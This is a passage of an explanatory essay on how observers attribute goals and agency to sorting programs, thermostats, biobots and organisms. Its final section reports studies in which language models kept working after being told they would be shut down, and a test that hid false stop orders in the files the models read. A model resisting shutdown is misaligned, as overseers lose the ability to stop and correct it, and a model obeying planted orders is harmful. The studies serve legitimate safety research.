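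The score also depends on what the observer counts as a decision. If the observer treats the size of the rock in the pipe as fixed, *n* is 1 and the rock's score is 0. If the observer instead treats its size as a choice among eight, only one of which blocks the pipe, the same rock scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, any system without randomness gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal is to perform the actions it performs.

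With the variables fixed, MEG could still help with the sorting lists. A bubble cell swaps with a neighbour exactly when the pair is in the wrong order, so each decision scores a full bit for the goal of reducing inversions, which is what its programmers intended. For the goal of standing next to cells of its own algotype, a single decision in a freshly shuffled list scores zero, because swaps depend on the cells' values, which are unrelated to the types around them. Nobody seems to have calculated this second score for later in a run. If it rose, researchers would have to check that the cells' different speeds weren't responsible.

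Applying MEG to living biobots would be harder because the calculation requires knowing what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Recorded paths don't include this information, and nobody can instruct a xenobot to swim another way. A good simulation might provide the missing information.

### Attributing beliefs as well

A system's goal alone rarely predicts what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs about the world. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) therefore attributes both goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, which are systems whose behaviour is partly random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this work using coinduction, a mathematical technique for reasoning about processes that may never end.

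Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a definition that doesn't involve comparing predictions and is easy to try on a thermostat. The observer supposes a world whose true state is hidden and matches each internal state of the system to a belief about that world. The system counts as a rational agent in that world if its internal states change as beliefs should when new evidence arrives, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal.

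Suppose a thermostat's only internal states are "on" and "off", where "on" stands for certainty that the room is too cold and "off" for certainty that it isn't. If the sensor is never wrong, a cold reading should produce the first belief and a warm reading the second. The interpretation works because the thermostat switches on after a cold reading and off after a warm one.

Now suppose the sensor is right only 90% of the time and the room's temperature changes slowly. If cold and warm were equally likely to begin with, one cold reading should produce 90% confidence that the room is cold, and a second should raise it to about 99%. A two-position switch is in the same position after one cold reading as after two, so it can't represent both levels of confidence, and the interpretation fails. Only the observer's assumptions about the thermostat's surroundings have changed.

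This check is strict about beliefs but can be very lax about goals. If all outcomes are equally good under the supposed goal, every action is optimal, and the system passes that part of the test whatever it does.

### How much better than blind search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure something slightly different, which is how efficiently a system reaches a goal state. They define search efficiency as

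*K* = log₁₀(cost of a blind search / cost of the system's own search)

A system that does no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold increase in efficiency. Before calculating *K*, the observer has to specify a problem space, which consists of the possible states, the available moves and their costs, the impossible moves, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system looks. The blind search then picks at random from the same possible moves at the same costs.

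Chis-Ciure and Levin apply this to models of two organisms, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal and a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a new one that can tolerate barium. Using assumptions they call conservative, they report that such organisms are between two hundred and a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as blind search, which is a *K* of about 2.3 to 21.

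The ball in the bowl can match the lower of these figures. If we divide the slope into 200 equal steps and fill the bowl with syrup to keep the ball from overshooting, the ball reaches the bottom in 200 steps. A blind walker that starts at the rim and moves up or down at random needs 200², or 40,000, on average. The ball is therefore 200 times as efficient, and dividing the slope into 2,000 steps would make it 2,000 times as efficient. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that a ball isn't searching, but *K* alone can't establish that, because the observer specifies the goal state before calculating *K*.

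Sorting shows how much depends on the choice of blind search. Chis-Ciure and Levin don't include the following calculation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a cell-view bubble sort of 100 numbers took 2,448.8 swaps on average. There are 100! possible orders, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷, so someone who kept reshuffling the whole list at random would need about that many attempts. This gives

*K* = log₁₀(9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 2,448.8) ≈ 154.6

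Strictly, the definition doesn't permit this baseline, because a bubble cell can't reshuffle the whole list. The blind search should swap randomly chosen neighbours instead, but this makes little difference. With three numbers in random order, random neighbour swaps take 5.8 moves on average to sort them, which is close to the number of possible orders, 6. With 100 numbers the agreement should be closer still, so *K* stays at about 155.

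Which moves the observer counts as impossible makes a far bigger difference to *K*. A bubble cell never swaps a correctly ordered pair. *K* is about 155 if the observer treats this as part of the cell's strategy. If the observer instead treats it as a limit on what the cell can do, the same limit applies to the blind search. Every swap the blind search can then make removes one inversion, so it sorts the list in exactly as many swaps as bubble sort, and *K* is 0.

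| Baseline | Average cost | *K* of the bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffling the whole list | About 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ reshuffles | 154.6 |
| Swapping random neighbours | About as many swaps | About 155 |
| Swapping random neighbours that are in the wrong order | The same as bubble sort | 0 |
| Insertion sort | 2,482.8 swaps | 0.006 |

The last row isn't really a *K*, since insertion sort isn't blind. It is the difference between the *K* values of the two sorts, which Chis-Ciure and Levin use to compare systems. The cost of the blind search cancels out of this difference:

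*K*₁ − *K*₂ = log₁₀(cost₂ / cost₁)

When two systems face the same problem, one can therefore compare them without a blind search. Here, even the 0.006 reflects only which lists happened to come up, because both rules need one swap per inversion.

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that dividing by the work a blind search would take adjusts for the difficulty of the task, but it does so only partly. Bubble sort has a *K* of 5.2 on 10 numbers and 21.7 on 24. The second figure is slightly above the highest reported for the organisms, though few people would conclude that applying the same rule to a longer list makes it more intelligent than a flatworm.

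They acknowledge that *K* "is only as good as the null model". They also anticipate the objection that organisms obviously beat blind search, and reply that *K* turns this truism into something researchers can calculate, compare and refute. *K* is reasonable for comparing two amoebas in the same chemical gradient, but much less convincing as a single scale for amoebas, flatworms and brains.

### Agency relative to a frame

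Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a better formula could not remove such choices. They start from a common definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice that the system doesn't settle before deciding whether it meets any one of these conditions.

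The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which one can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a thermostat's boundary might include the boiler or leave it out.

The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. For example, a wrecking ball's operator is a better candidate than the wall for the source of the wall's collapse, but only a model that includes the operator can show this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method identifies an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another, although the two versions are essentially the same causal model.

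It is too easy to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 °C could be said to have the goal of calling for 20 °C, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything. To exclude such goals, an observer needs another criterion, such as a preference for goals that are simple or useful for prediction.

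A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if adaptation only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule itself to change. MEG and *Discovering Agents* differ on essentially the same point in how they treat reflexes.

Abel and colleagues call the combination of these four choices a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

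Abel and colleagues call several of the choices "arbitrary", and this is the weakest part of their argument. An observer has to draw a boundary somewhere, but some boundaries are useless for prediction, such as one that groups the thermostat's dial with the neighbour's cat. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but say it is unclear which principles of this kind are defensible. If one principle were clearly the best, agency would still depend on a frame, but observers would have little reason to disagree about which frame to use.

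### A governor that makes predictions

James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a steady speed, is an old test case for this problem. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls attached. When the wheel speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine slows down, the balls drop, and the valve opens again.

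In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of a system that works without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. The governor's balls, linkage and valve all push on one another at once, so it does none of this in separate steps.

In 2020, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that one can nevertheless describe the governor as making predictions about the engine and acting to reduce its errors. They used active inference, a theory that grew out of Friston's free energy principle. A much simpler model than theirs gives the idea. Let *ω* be the speed of the wheel and *ω*\* the speed at which it settles, and suppose that

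d*ω*/d*t* = −*k*(*ω* − *ω*\*)

Now treat *ω*\* as the governor's prediction, and define its squared error as *F* = ½(*ω* − *ω*\*)². The same equation becomes

d*ω*/d*t* = −*k* d*F*/d*ω*

which describes a system whose speed always changes so as to reduce the error of its prediction. The mathematics is correct, but the second equation contains nothing that was not in the first. The ball in the syrup obeys it too, if one supposes that the ball predicts it will be at the bottom.

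*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor can *be* a model of its environment because its parts vary along with the engine. Saying that it *has* a model, which it uses to make inferences, is justified if the claim leads to new, testable predictions that researchers would not otherwise have made.

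If workers disconnected the machinery from the engine at noon every day, the wheel would suddenly have less to drive. A controller with a model of the factory might learn to start closing the valve shortly before noon. Watt's governor would close it only after the wheel had begun to speed up, no matter how many days it had been running. It is therefore correct to say that the governor predicts the engine's speed, but an engineer learns nothing new from that description.

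### Velocity also depends on a frame

If goals depend on a frame, they could still be real. Velocity is real, and it also depends on a frame. A passenger sitting in a train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the seat.

But this seems to be a problem for the idea of an artefact of observation. The list's apparent retreat from its goal was an artefact because it disappeared when the measure changed from Sortedness to inversions. The passenger's velocity also disappears when the frame changes from the track to the seat, so why is the retreat an artefact but not the velocity?

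A statement about velocity is complete only if it specifies a frame of reference. "The passenger is moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track" is true for everyone, including the person in the next seat. "Sortedness fell from 75% to 50%" is also true for everyone. The artefact was the further claim that the list had moved away from its goal, which specified no measure, just as "the passenger is moving" specifies no frame.

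Velocity also has a rule for converting between frames. At everyday speeds, if a train travels at 100 kilometres per hour and a passenger walks forwards at 5, the passenger passes the trackside at 105. Nobody yet has a comparable rule for agency that would convert a MEG score into a *K*, or show how either would change if the observer redrew the system's boundary.

The other advantage is that some quantities are the same in every frame. Observers on the track and on the train agree about how fast two trains are approaching each other, and so about how bad a collision would be. For agency, the best candidates for such quantities are the results of interventions. Observers who disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal will still agree about whether the boiler comes on when somebody opens a window, and whether the thermostat adjusts after somebody rewires the heater.

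Goals can therefore be frame-dependent and still be real, but some claims about them are incomplete without the frame. Anyone who reports that anthrobots seek out damage should say which rival descriptions and baseline they used, just as anyone who reports a speed should say what it is relative to.

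## Must a goal matter to the system that pursues it?

If a room with a thermostat set to 20 °C stays at 12 °C all winter, the householder suffers but the thermostat doesn't. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why 20 °C isn't the thermostat's own goal. On the self-maintenance account, a system has goals of its own only if its own activity keeps it in existence, which gives it something to lose. This account would also leave observers less freedom to choose a frame, because the system itself would determine its boundary and what counts as success.

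### How a cell comes to have something at stake

The argument relies on a difference between living cells and manufactured objects, which Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes in detail. It goes roughly like this:

1. A cell's parts keep breaking down, so it has to keep replacing them.
2. It makes the replacements itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, the conditions inside the cell allow the proteins to fold into working shapes, and the membrane keeps those conditions steady by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others.
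3. The cycle can fail. If the membrane leaks too much, the proteins stop folding properly, and the cell can no longer repair the membrane.
4. Some conditions therefore help the cell to go on existing and others threaten it, whether or not anyone is watching. What the cell does can succeed or fail by that standard.

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but the flame doesn't make its own wick. Jaeger argues that organisms go further by using energy to build the structures that direct that energy, such as enzymes and membranes.

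A toy model shows how a standard could arise without an observer. Let *x* be the amount of enzyme in a cell. The enzymes together produce more enzyme, and they also decay:

d*x*/d*t* = 2.5*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − *x*

At *x* = 2, production balances decay. If something reduces *x* to 1, *x* climbs back to 2, but if *x* drops below 0.5, it falls to zero and the cell dies. Nobody chose the threshold of 0.5. If the food supply shrinks until the 2.5 drops below 2, the cell can't survive whatever the value of *x*.

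However, the equation has two stable resting states, 2 and 0, and nothing in it marks one as success and the other as failure. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that if a goal were just a state that a system settles into, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. A defender can single out survival because at 0 there is no system left for anything to be good or bad for, but this assumes that whatever keeps a system in existence is good for it. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces this way of thinking from the philosopher Hans Jonas through a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, and finds its definitions of value and norms problematically ambiguous. The weakest step in the argument seems to be the move from "the cell will cease to exist unless it does this" to "the cell ought to do this".

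### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned the idea into a definition with three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. A cell produces its own membrane and internal processes, so its boundary doesn't depend on anyone's convenience.

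Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of its activity. This is harder to define than it sounds. Barandiaran and colleagues considered requiring the system to supply the energy, but a gliding bird uses the wind. They also considered measuring which side has more influence on the other, but a person who dives off a cliff and one who falls off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. They settled on the idea that an agent sometimes changes the terms of its interaction with its environment. Leaving out some detail, they write this as

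d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

where *S* is the state of the system and *E* that of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The asymmetry comes from *p*, a condition that *F* and *G* depend on and that the system can change. When the diver pushes off, her muscles change *p*, and she goes from standing on rock to falling.

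Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition like *p* or as one more variable. The definition was meant to work without an observer, but this choice makes it partly dependent on a frame again.

Normativity means the system regulates its activity by its own standard. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor doesn't serve any norm, so it isn't an action. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's norm of staying warm is satisfied, but the cat is the one acting. Of their examples, only a bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, and only if its swimming depends on its metabolism.

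That qualification excludes some of what *E. coli* does. Adler's mutants, for example, swam towards a sugar they couldn't use. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat mechanisms that usually benefit an organism but run independently of the rest of it, such as reflexes. Under their full definition, a system is also an agent only with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, so the same bacterium could be an agent when it regulates its salt balance but not when it swims towards a sugar it can't use.

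### Goals that don't keep anyone alive

If all goals came from the need to survive, it would be hard to explain why people climb mountains, go on hunger strike or smoke. Jaeger addresses such exceptions in a footnote, where he says that self-sacrifice in organisms usually benefits their offspring, relatives or other members of their species, and that human suicide takes considerable effort because it has to overcome an innate instinct. The first answer is good evolutionary biology, but it explains the goal by natural selection instead of by the organism's self-maintenance, which was supposed to be the source of goals.

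Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer because they never restricted self-maintenance to the body. A habit can also maintain itself. Barandiaran and Rama compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but many habits that support one another can form an identity with its own conditions for survival. For example, someone may want ginger ale in a particular glass because it reminds her of home, even though tap water would keep her alive just as well.

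They also set three conditions for behaviour to count as pursuing a goal. It has to start in relation to the goal, so someone who happens to find a 50-euro note while walking down the street wasn't pursuing it. It has to adjust to disturbances and obstacles, as in the older tests of persistence and plasticity. The third condition, which is new, is that the behaviour has to end in the right way: after success, the agent moves on to something else that fits with its other goals, and after failure it tries again differently or gives up and turns to another goal.

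Their main example is an error that infants of about 8 to 12 months make. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A anyway. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. Infants' behavior after a failed search suggests that they did have that goal. They look at the adults more, and psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that some go straight on to search B.

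A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does nothing of this kind, and neither does a thermostat that keeps calling for heat from a broken boiler. To apply this requirement to a biobot, researchers could look at what it does after it reaches its supposed goal or fails to, which they have hardly examined.

This explains mountaineers and smokers quite well, but it is harder to apply to people who knowingly die for a cause, since their habits die with them. One could say they are staying true to an identity, but then "self-maintenance" no longer requires the self to continue to exist.

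### Do algorithms only borrow their goals?

Jaeger uses the self-maintenance account to argue that algorithms are not agents. An organism's primary goal is to keep making itself, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and target from people, so it always acts on someone's behalf. Jaeger accepts that a program can select its own tasks from a range, and that its target may be very indirect, as it is for a language model, but he thinks the target still comes from outside.

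In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) similarly conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects that of their makers. Organisms, by contrast, have to find food, avoid being eaten and keep rebuilding themselves, and each is the product of a long history of reproduction.

A goal's origin can't determine whether it is the system's own, though. People bred sheepdogs to herd, and shepherds train them to do it on command, but the dogs still seem to want to herd. Children also get many of their goals from their parents, and those goals are still their own. The stronger part of Jaeger's argument is that a dog starves if it never finds food, while nothing happens to an algorithm that misses its target.

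Jaeger's second argument is that organisms and computers are built differently. Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that the same program can run on many machines. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the genes help to make the enzymes that read and copy the genes. He concludes that organisms and computers are exact opposites in this respect, which conflicts with Levin's practice of placing both on one spectrum.

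Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post, *Why TAME is lame*. According to *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024), a reply on the footnotes2plato blog, Jaeger's main scientific charge is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Jaeger also thinks that Levin's experimental work presupposes a particular metaphysics. The reply objects to the tone of Jaeger's post and disagrees with him, saying that Levin attributes minds to things only where doing so helps to make predictions. That was a fair description of Levin's published position in 2024, but *Ingressing Minds* has since made Jaeger's suspicion about metaphysics look more reasonable.

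None of this rules out agency in biobots, whose cells make their own parts. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

### A list, a thermostat and two biobots

Barandiaran and colleagues didn't discuss sorting programs or biobots, but one can apply their conditions to what other researchers have found.

| System | Does it make and maintain itself? | Is it the source of its activity? | Does it act by a norm of its own? |
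|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting list | No | Doubtful | No |
| Thermostat | No | Partly, since it switches the boiler | No |
| Xenobot | Its cells do; the whole body is unclear | It powers its own swimming but may not regulate it | Perhaps in healing, apparently not in swimming |
| Anthrobot | Its cells do; the whole body is unclear | The same | Perhaps in healing, apparently not in nerve repair |

The list is the easiest case. Zhang and colleagues call its numbers cells, but a number doesn't decay or depend on other numbers to exist, and the computer stores a shuffled list as securely as a sorted one. If the programmers deleted any number that stayed out of place for too long, disorder would threaten the list, but only because of a rule they had added. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency.

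The thermostat is also a clear case as long as the temperature makes no difference to it. But if a thermostat in a mountain hut had electronics that failed below −20 °C, it would protect itself by keeping the hut warm. It still wouldn't be an agent by this definition, because it does nothing to make or repair its parts, but one could reasonably say it has slightly more at stake than the one in the living room.

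Living on yolk and never eating doesn't disqualify xenobots as systems that maintain themselves, though they are a difficult case for another reason. A chick in an egg also lives on yolk, and adult mayflies have no working mouths. Both are alive, even though a limited store of food shortens how long an organism can live.

The main question is whether the xenobot maintains itself as a whole or is a collection of cells that each maintain themselves. By the definition, the component processes should run down without the network they belong to. But frog cells can survive for some time on their own, as the loose cells in the replication experiments did. Researchers could compare how long the same kind of cells live in a xenobot and separately in the same water. If they lived much longer together, the body would be contributing to their survival.

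Even then, a xenobot might meet the conditions in some of its activities but not in others. Closing a wound restores the barrier between the xenobot and the water, so it plausibly helps to maintain the body. Swimming doesn't bring in food, though it might bring in oxygen by stirring the water. To meet the conditions, a xenobot would also have to adjust its swimming to its needs, for example by beating its cilia harder when oxygen was low. Nobody seems to have tested whether xenobots do this.

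Most of this also applies to anthrobots. In the scratch experiments, any benefit from closing the gap went to the nerve cells, so they are like the kitten. The superbot is like the mother cat if it regulates something and like a blanket if it doesn't, and the experiments didn't show that it regulates anything.

### Is there a line between organisms and machines?

Levin replies that critics rely on a distinction that no longer works. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), he and Bongard argued that people usually contrast organisms with old-fashioned machines, which are predictable and fully designed by humans. Evolutionary programs now design robots, as one designed the first xenobots, and learning systems surprise their makers. If predictability and human design were what set machines apart from organisms, engineering has already begun to remove those differences.

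Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, adds that critics seldom say whether they mean the machines of the last century, those of today or any that engineers could ever build. They also have trouble classifying hybrids, such as people with implants or robots controlled by living neurons. As in TAME, he would treat something as a machine only where that is useful, so an orthopaedic surgeon should treat the body as one but a psychoanalyst should not. He even says not to hire a heating engineer who doesn't think thermostats have "nano-goals".

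This argument works against anyone who leaves "machine" undefined, but Jaeger defines it as a system equivalent to Turing's model of a computer, which does one precisely defined operation after another. The three conditions don't mention machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk also notes this in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and uses the conditions to examine groups of people and combinations of humans and machines.

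Hybrids show that self-maintenance comes in degrees. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body can't make or repair, but nobody thinks she has stopped being an agent. Everyone also depends on vitamins that the body can't make. The account therefore can't require a system to make everything it needs, and it has no exact threshold for how much the system must make.

Artificial systems that partly maintain themselves raise the same problem. A robot vacuum cleaner acts to keep itself running by returning to its charger when its battery is low. But it doesn't replace its brushes, and somebody could leave it switched off for a year without harming it much. Some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for many years, though, so tolerating a long shutdown doesn't decisively separate the robot from living things.

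Another example comes from chemistry, where Martin Hanczyc and colleagues made oil droplets in 2007 that propel themselves through alkaline water. Fuel in the droplet reacts with the water to produce soap-like molecules, which set the droplet moving. The movement carries it into fresh water, which keeps the reaction going. The droplet runs on a fixed supply of fuel, as a xenobot does, but it can't rebuild itself.

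Jaeger admits that computer models can imitate the way a cell produces itself, but he thinks such a model would not be alive. This is partly because of mathematical arguments that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete, and partly because software is cut off from the physical world in a way that cells are not. He says putting the software in a robot wouldn't change this. But an automated factory could, hypothetically, mine its own materials and make all its own parts, including the chips that ran its software, and fall into ruin if it stopped. Its software would then help to make the hardware it ran on, much like the loop Jaeger describes in cells. He could reply that software and hardware are still separable in each chip, but he would then have to explain why that matters when the whole factory depends on its own work.

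The account's explanation of mountaineering makes it harder to exclude machines. If goals can come only from keeping a body alive, nearly all existing machines have no goals, but climbing a mountain is hard to explain. Allowing goals to come from a web of habits too removes that difficulty, but it means a robot with the right web of habits would also have goals. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this and see it as an opportunity for robotics.

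### Do goals give a system interests that deserve protection?

If the self-maintenance account is right, things can go well or badly for a bacterium. It doesn't follow that anyone owes the bacterium anything.

The philosopher Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every organism has a good of its own, which it pursues in its own way, and that it therefore deserves moral consideration even if it feels nothing. Peter Singer argued instead, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), that only a being that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests. On this view, a mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road, because it would suffer, but a stone has no interests.

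Taylor's position would apply to xenobots if they count as organisms, and to their cells in any case. It would also apply to the bacteria that a parent kills by sterilising a bottle, and perhaps to tumour cells. Saying that bacteria and tumour cells have interests that count for very little would hardly differ in practice from saying that they have none.

Singer's requirement explains why harm to a mouse matters in a way that harm to a bacterium seems not to, since the bacterium presumably feels nothing when its membrane fails. But nobody has a reliable test for feeling in something very unlike an animal. Ordinary xenobots have no nerve cells, so there is little more reason to suspect feeling in them than in frog skin kept in a laboratory dish.

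The ethicists Simon Coghlan and Kobi Leins raised the question of xenobots' moral status in 2020, soon after the first ones appeared. Neurobots have made the question less hypothetical. Their electrically active nerve cells are probably not enough for them to feel anything. If researchers added sensory cells and connections like those that carry pain in animals, the case for precautions would be much stronger, whatever the neurobots were trying to do.

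Levin's terminology could blur the difference between having goals and having feelings. Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* quotes the claim in his framework that sentience is "fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity", but explains that he is concerned with cognitive function, not conscious experience. As with the brain cells that played Pong, evidence of "sentience" in this sense isn't evidence that a system can feel pain.

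*Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* recounts a conversation in which Levin warned that misclassifying a system can waste effort or lead to serious moral lapses. He is right that treating a sentient creature as a mere mechanism would be a grave mistake. But a goal in the minimal sense is not enough to create a moral claim, because even a thermostat has such a goal. In xenobot research, the animals with the clearest claim to protection are still the adult frogs that supply the eggs.

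## What do these cases teach about apparent goals in AI systems?

Zhang and colleagues argue from their sorting programs that people can understand the parts of a system such as an AI, or even have built them, without knowing what the system will do. Their reason is that even a few lines of code that students have used for decades can do things nobody wrote into them. They think that learning to predict and control the goals of new collective systems, including AI, is likely to be "of existential importance to human flourishing".

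Even transparent programs can surprise the people who write them, but the sorting study doesn't show that the surprising behaviour was a goal. Differences in speed explain most of the clustering, and the retreats disappear when the observer counts inversions, which are pairs of items in the wrong order. If the simple system had no unprogrammed goals, it can't be evidence that complex systems will have them.

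Sorting programs are also an odd comparison for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Somebody wrote every rule that a sorting cell follows, so unprogrammed behaviour seemed remarkable there. Developers instead train a language model on enormous amounts of text and then reward it for good answers, so its grammar and jokes are as unprogrammed as any goal it might have.

AI itself provides better evidence. Many models now work as agents, which can run commands and use other software. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents often set themselves intermediate aims without instruction, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. An agent that finds another library when the first is missing has a goal in the minimal sense. But that goal still serves a task that a person set, and the worry is about goals that nobody would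 want. The best-studied candidate for such a goal is an apparent wish not to be switched off.

### Models told to shut down

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some language models kept working after being told that they were about to be shut down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the researchers gave thirteen models maths problems to request and solve one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

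This looks like self-preservation, but the models also had instructions to solve the problems, which they couldn't do once they were off. A model whose only goal was to finish its work would behave the same way.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tried to distinguish the two readings by varying the instructions in a similar set-up. They work at Google DeepMind and mainly tested its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

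| What happened | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrived partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, but Gemini knew beforehand that this might happen and that it should comply | 84% |
| The same, but complying took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and Gemini learned that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice arrived after the task was finished | 100% |

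OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

The last condition works much like the devaluation test for rats. Once the answers are in, staying on no longer helps with the task. A model that had resisted to finish the task should now stop resisting, while a model that valued staying on for its own sake should continue. All three models stopped resisting, and the threat of replacement made no difference, although it should have given any system that wanted to survive more reason to resist.

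The figures depend heavily on what counts as complying. Schlatter and his colleagues counted only successful interference with the shutdown as a failure, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as a failure unless Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Gemini complied in 7% of runs by this stricter measure, but it didn't sabotage the shutdown in all the others. Often it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, and sometimes it made no request because it interpreted this as the way to accept the shutdown. The clearer instructions said both that shutdown came first and that Gemini should keep making requests, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may have occurred because they made it clearer how to comply.

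Gemini may also have treated the notice as part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the advance warning. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a visitor who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is to take the key without ending it.

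Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%. A bigger limitation is that a clear order could override a mild preference for staying on without removing it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this and conclude only that behaviour in this environment is too sensitive to the instructions to be good evidence of self-preservation.

The Palisade team also tried clearer instructions, with less success. By Thorstad's account, a request to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instructions added that this applied even if it interfered with the task, and fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over everything else. The team doesn't blame a survival drive either. Its paper's title, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, names much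 the same cause as the Google DeepMind post. The disagreement is mostly about how worrying it is that a model will put its task ahead of a request to stop.

BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication on o4-mini, with 100 runs per condition. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with the Google DeepMind wording. Palisade had found 23.4% for the same model. The write-up attributes the difference to its smaller sample, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so something else may have differed.

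### Newer models

No exact rerun on current models seems to have appeared, but Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them in a new way in *ShutdownMod*. They replayed records of programming work up to a random point, inserted a message telling the model to stop, and noted what it did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the message came from its authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

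The researchers also ran a version without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false order to stop in the files that the model was reading. In that last version, stopping was the mistake. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped by a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
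| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check who was asking, and it almost never obeyed a false order. These results suggest that it was cautious about orders from strangers, although the third column alone might make it look fairly determined to keep running. Gemini's good record in the third column looks less impressive given its 26 mistakes in the last one.

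The version with the check also told the models about a trusted operator and listed stopping as an option, so some of the improvement may come from those additions. Qwen wrote most of the responses that called the request suspicious, and few of those responses used the check.

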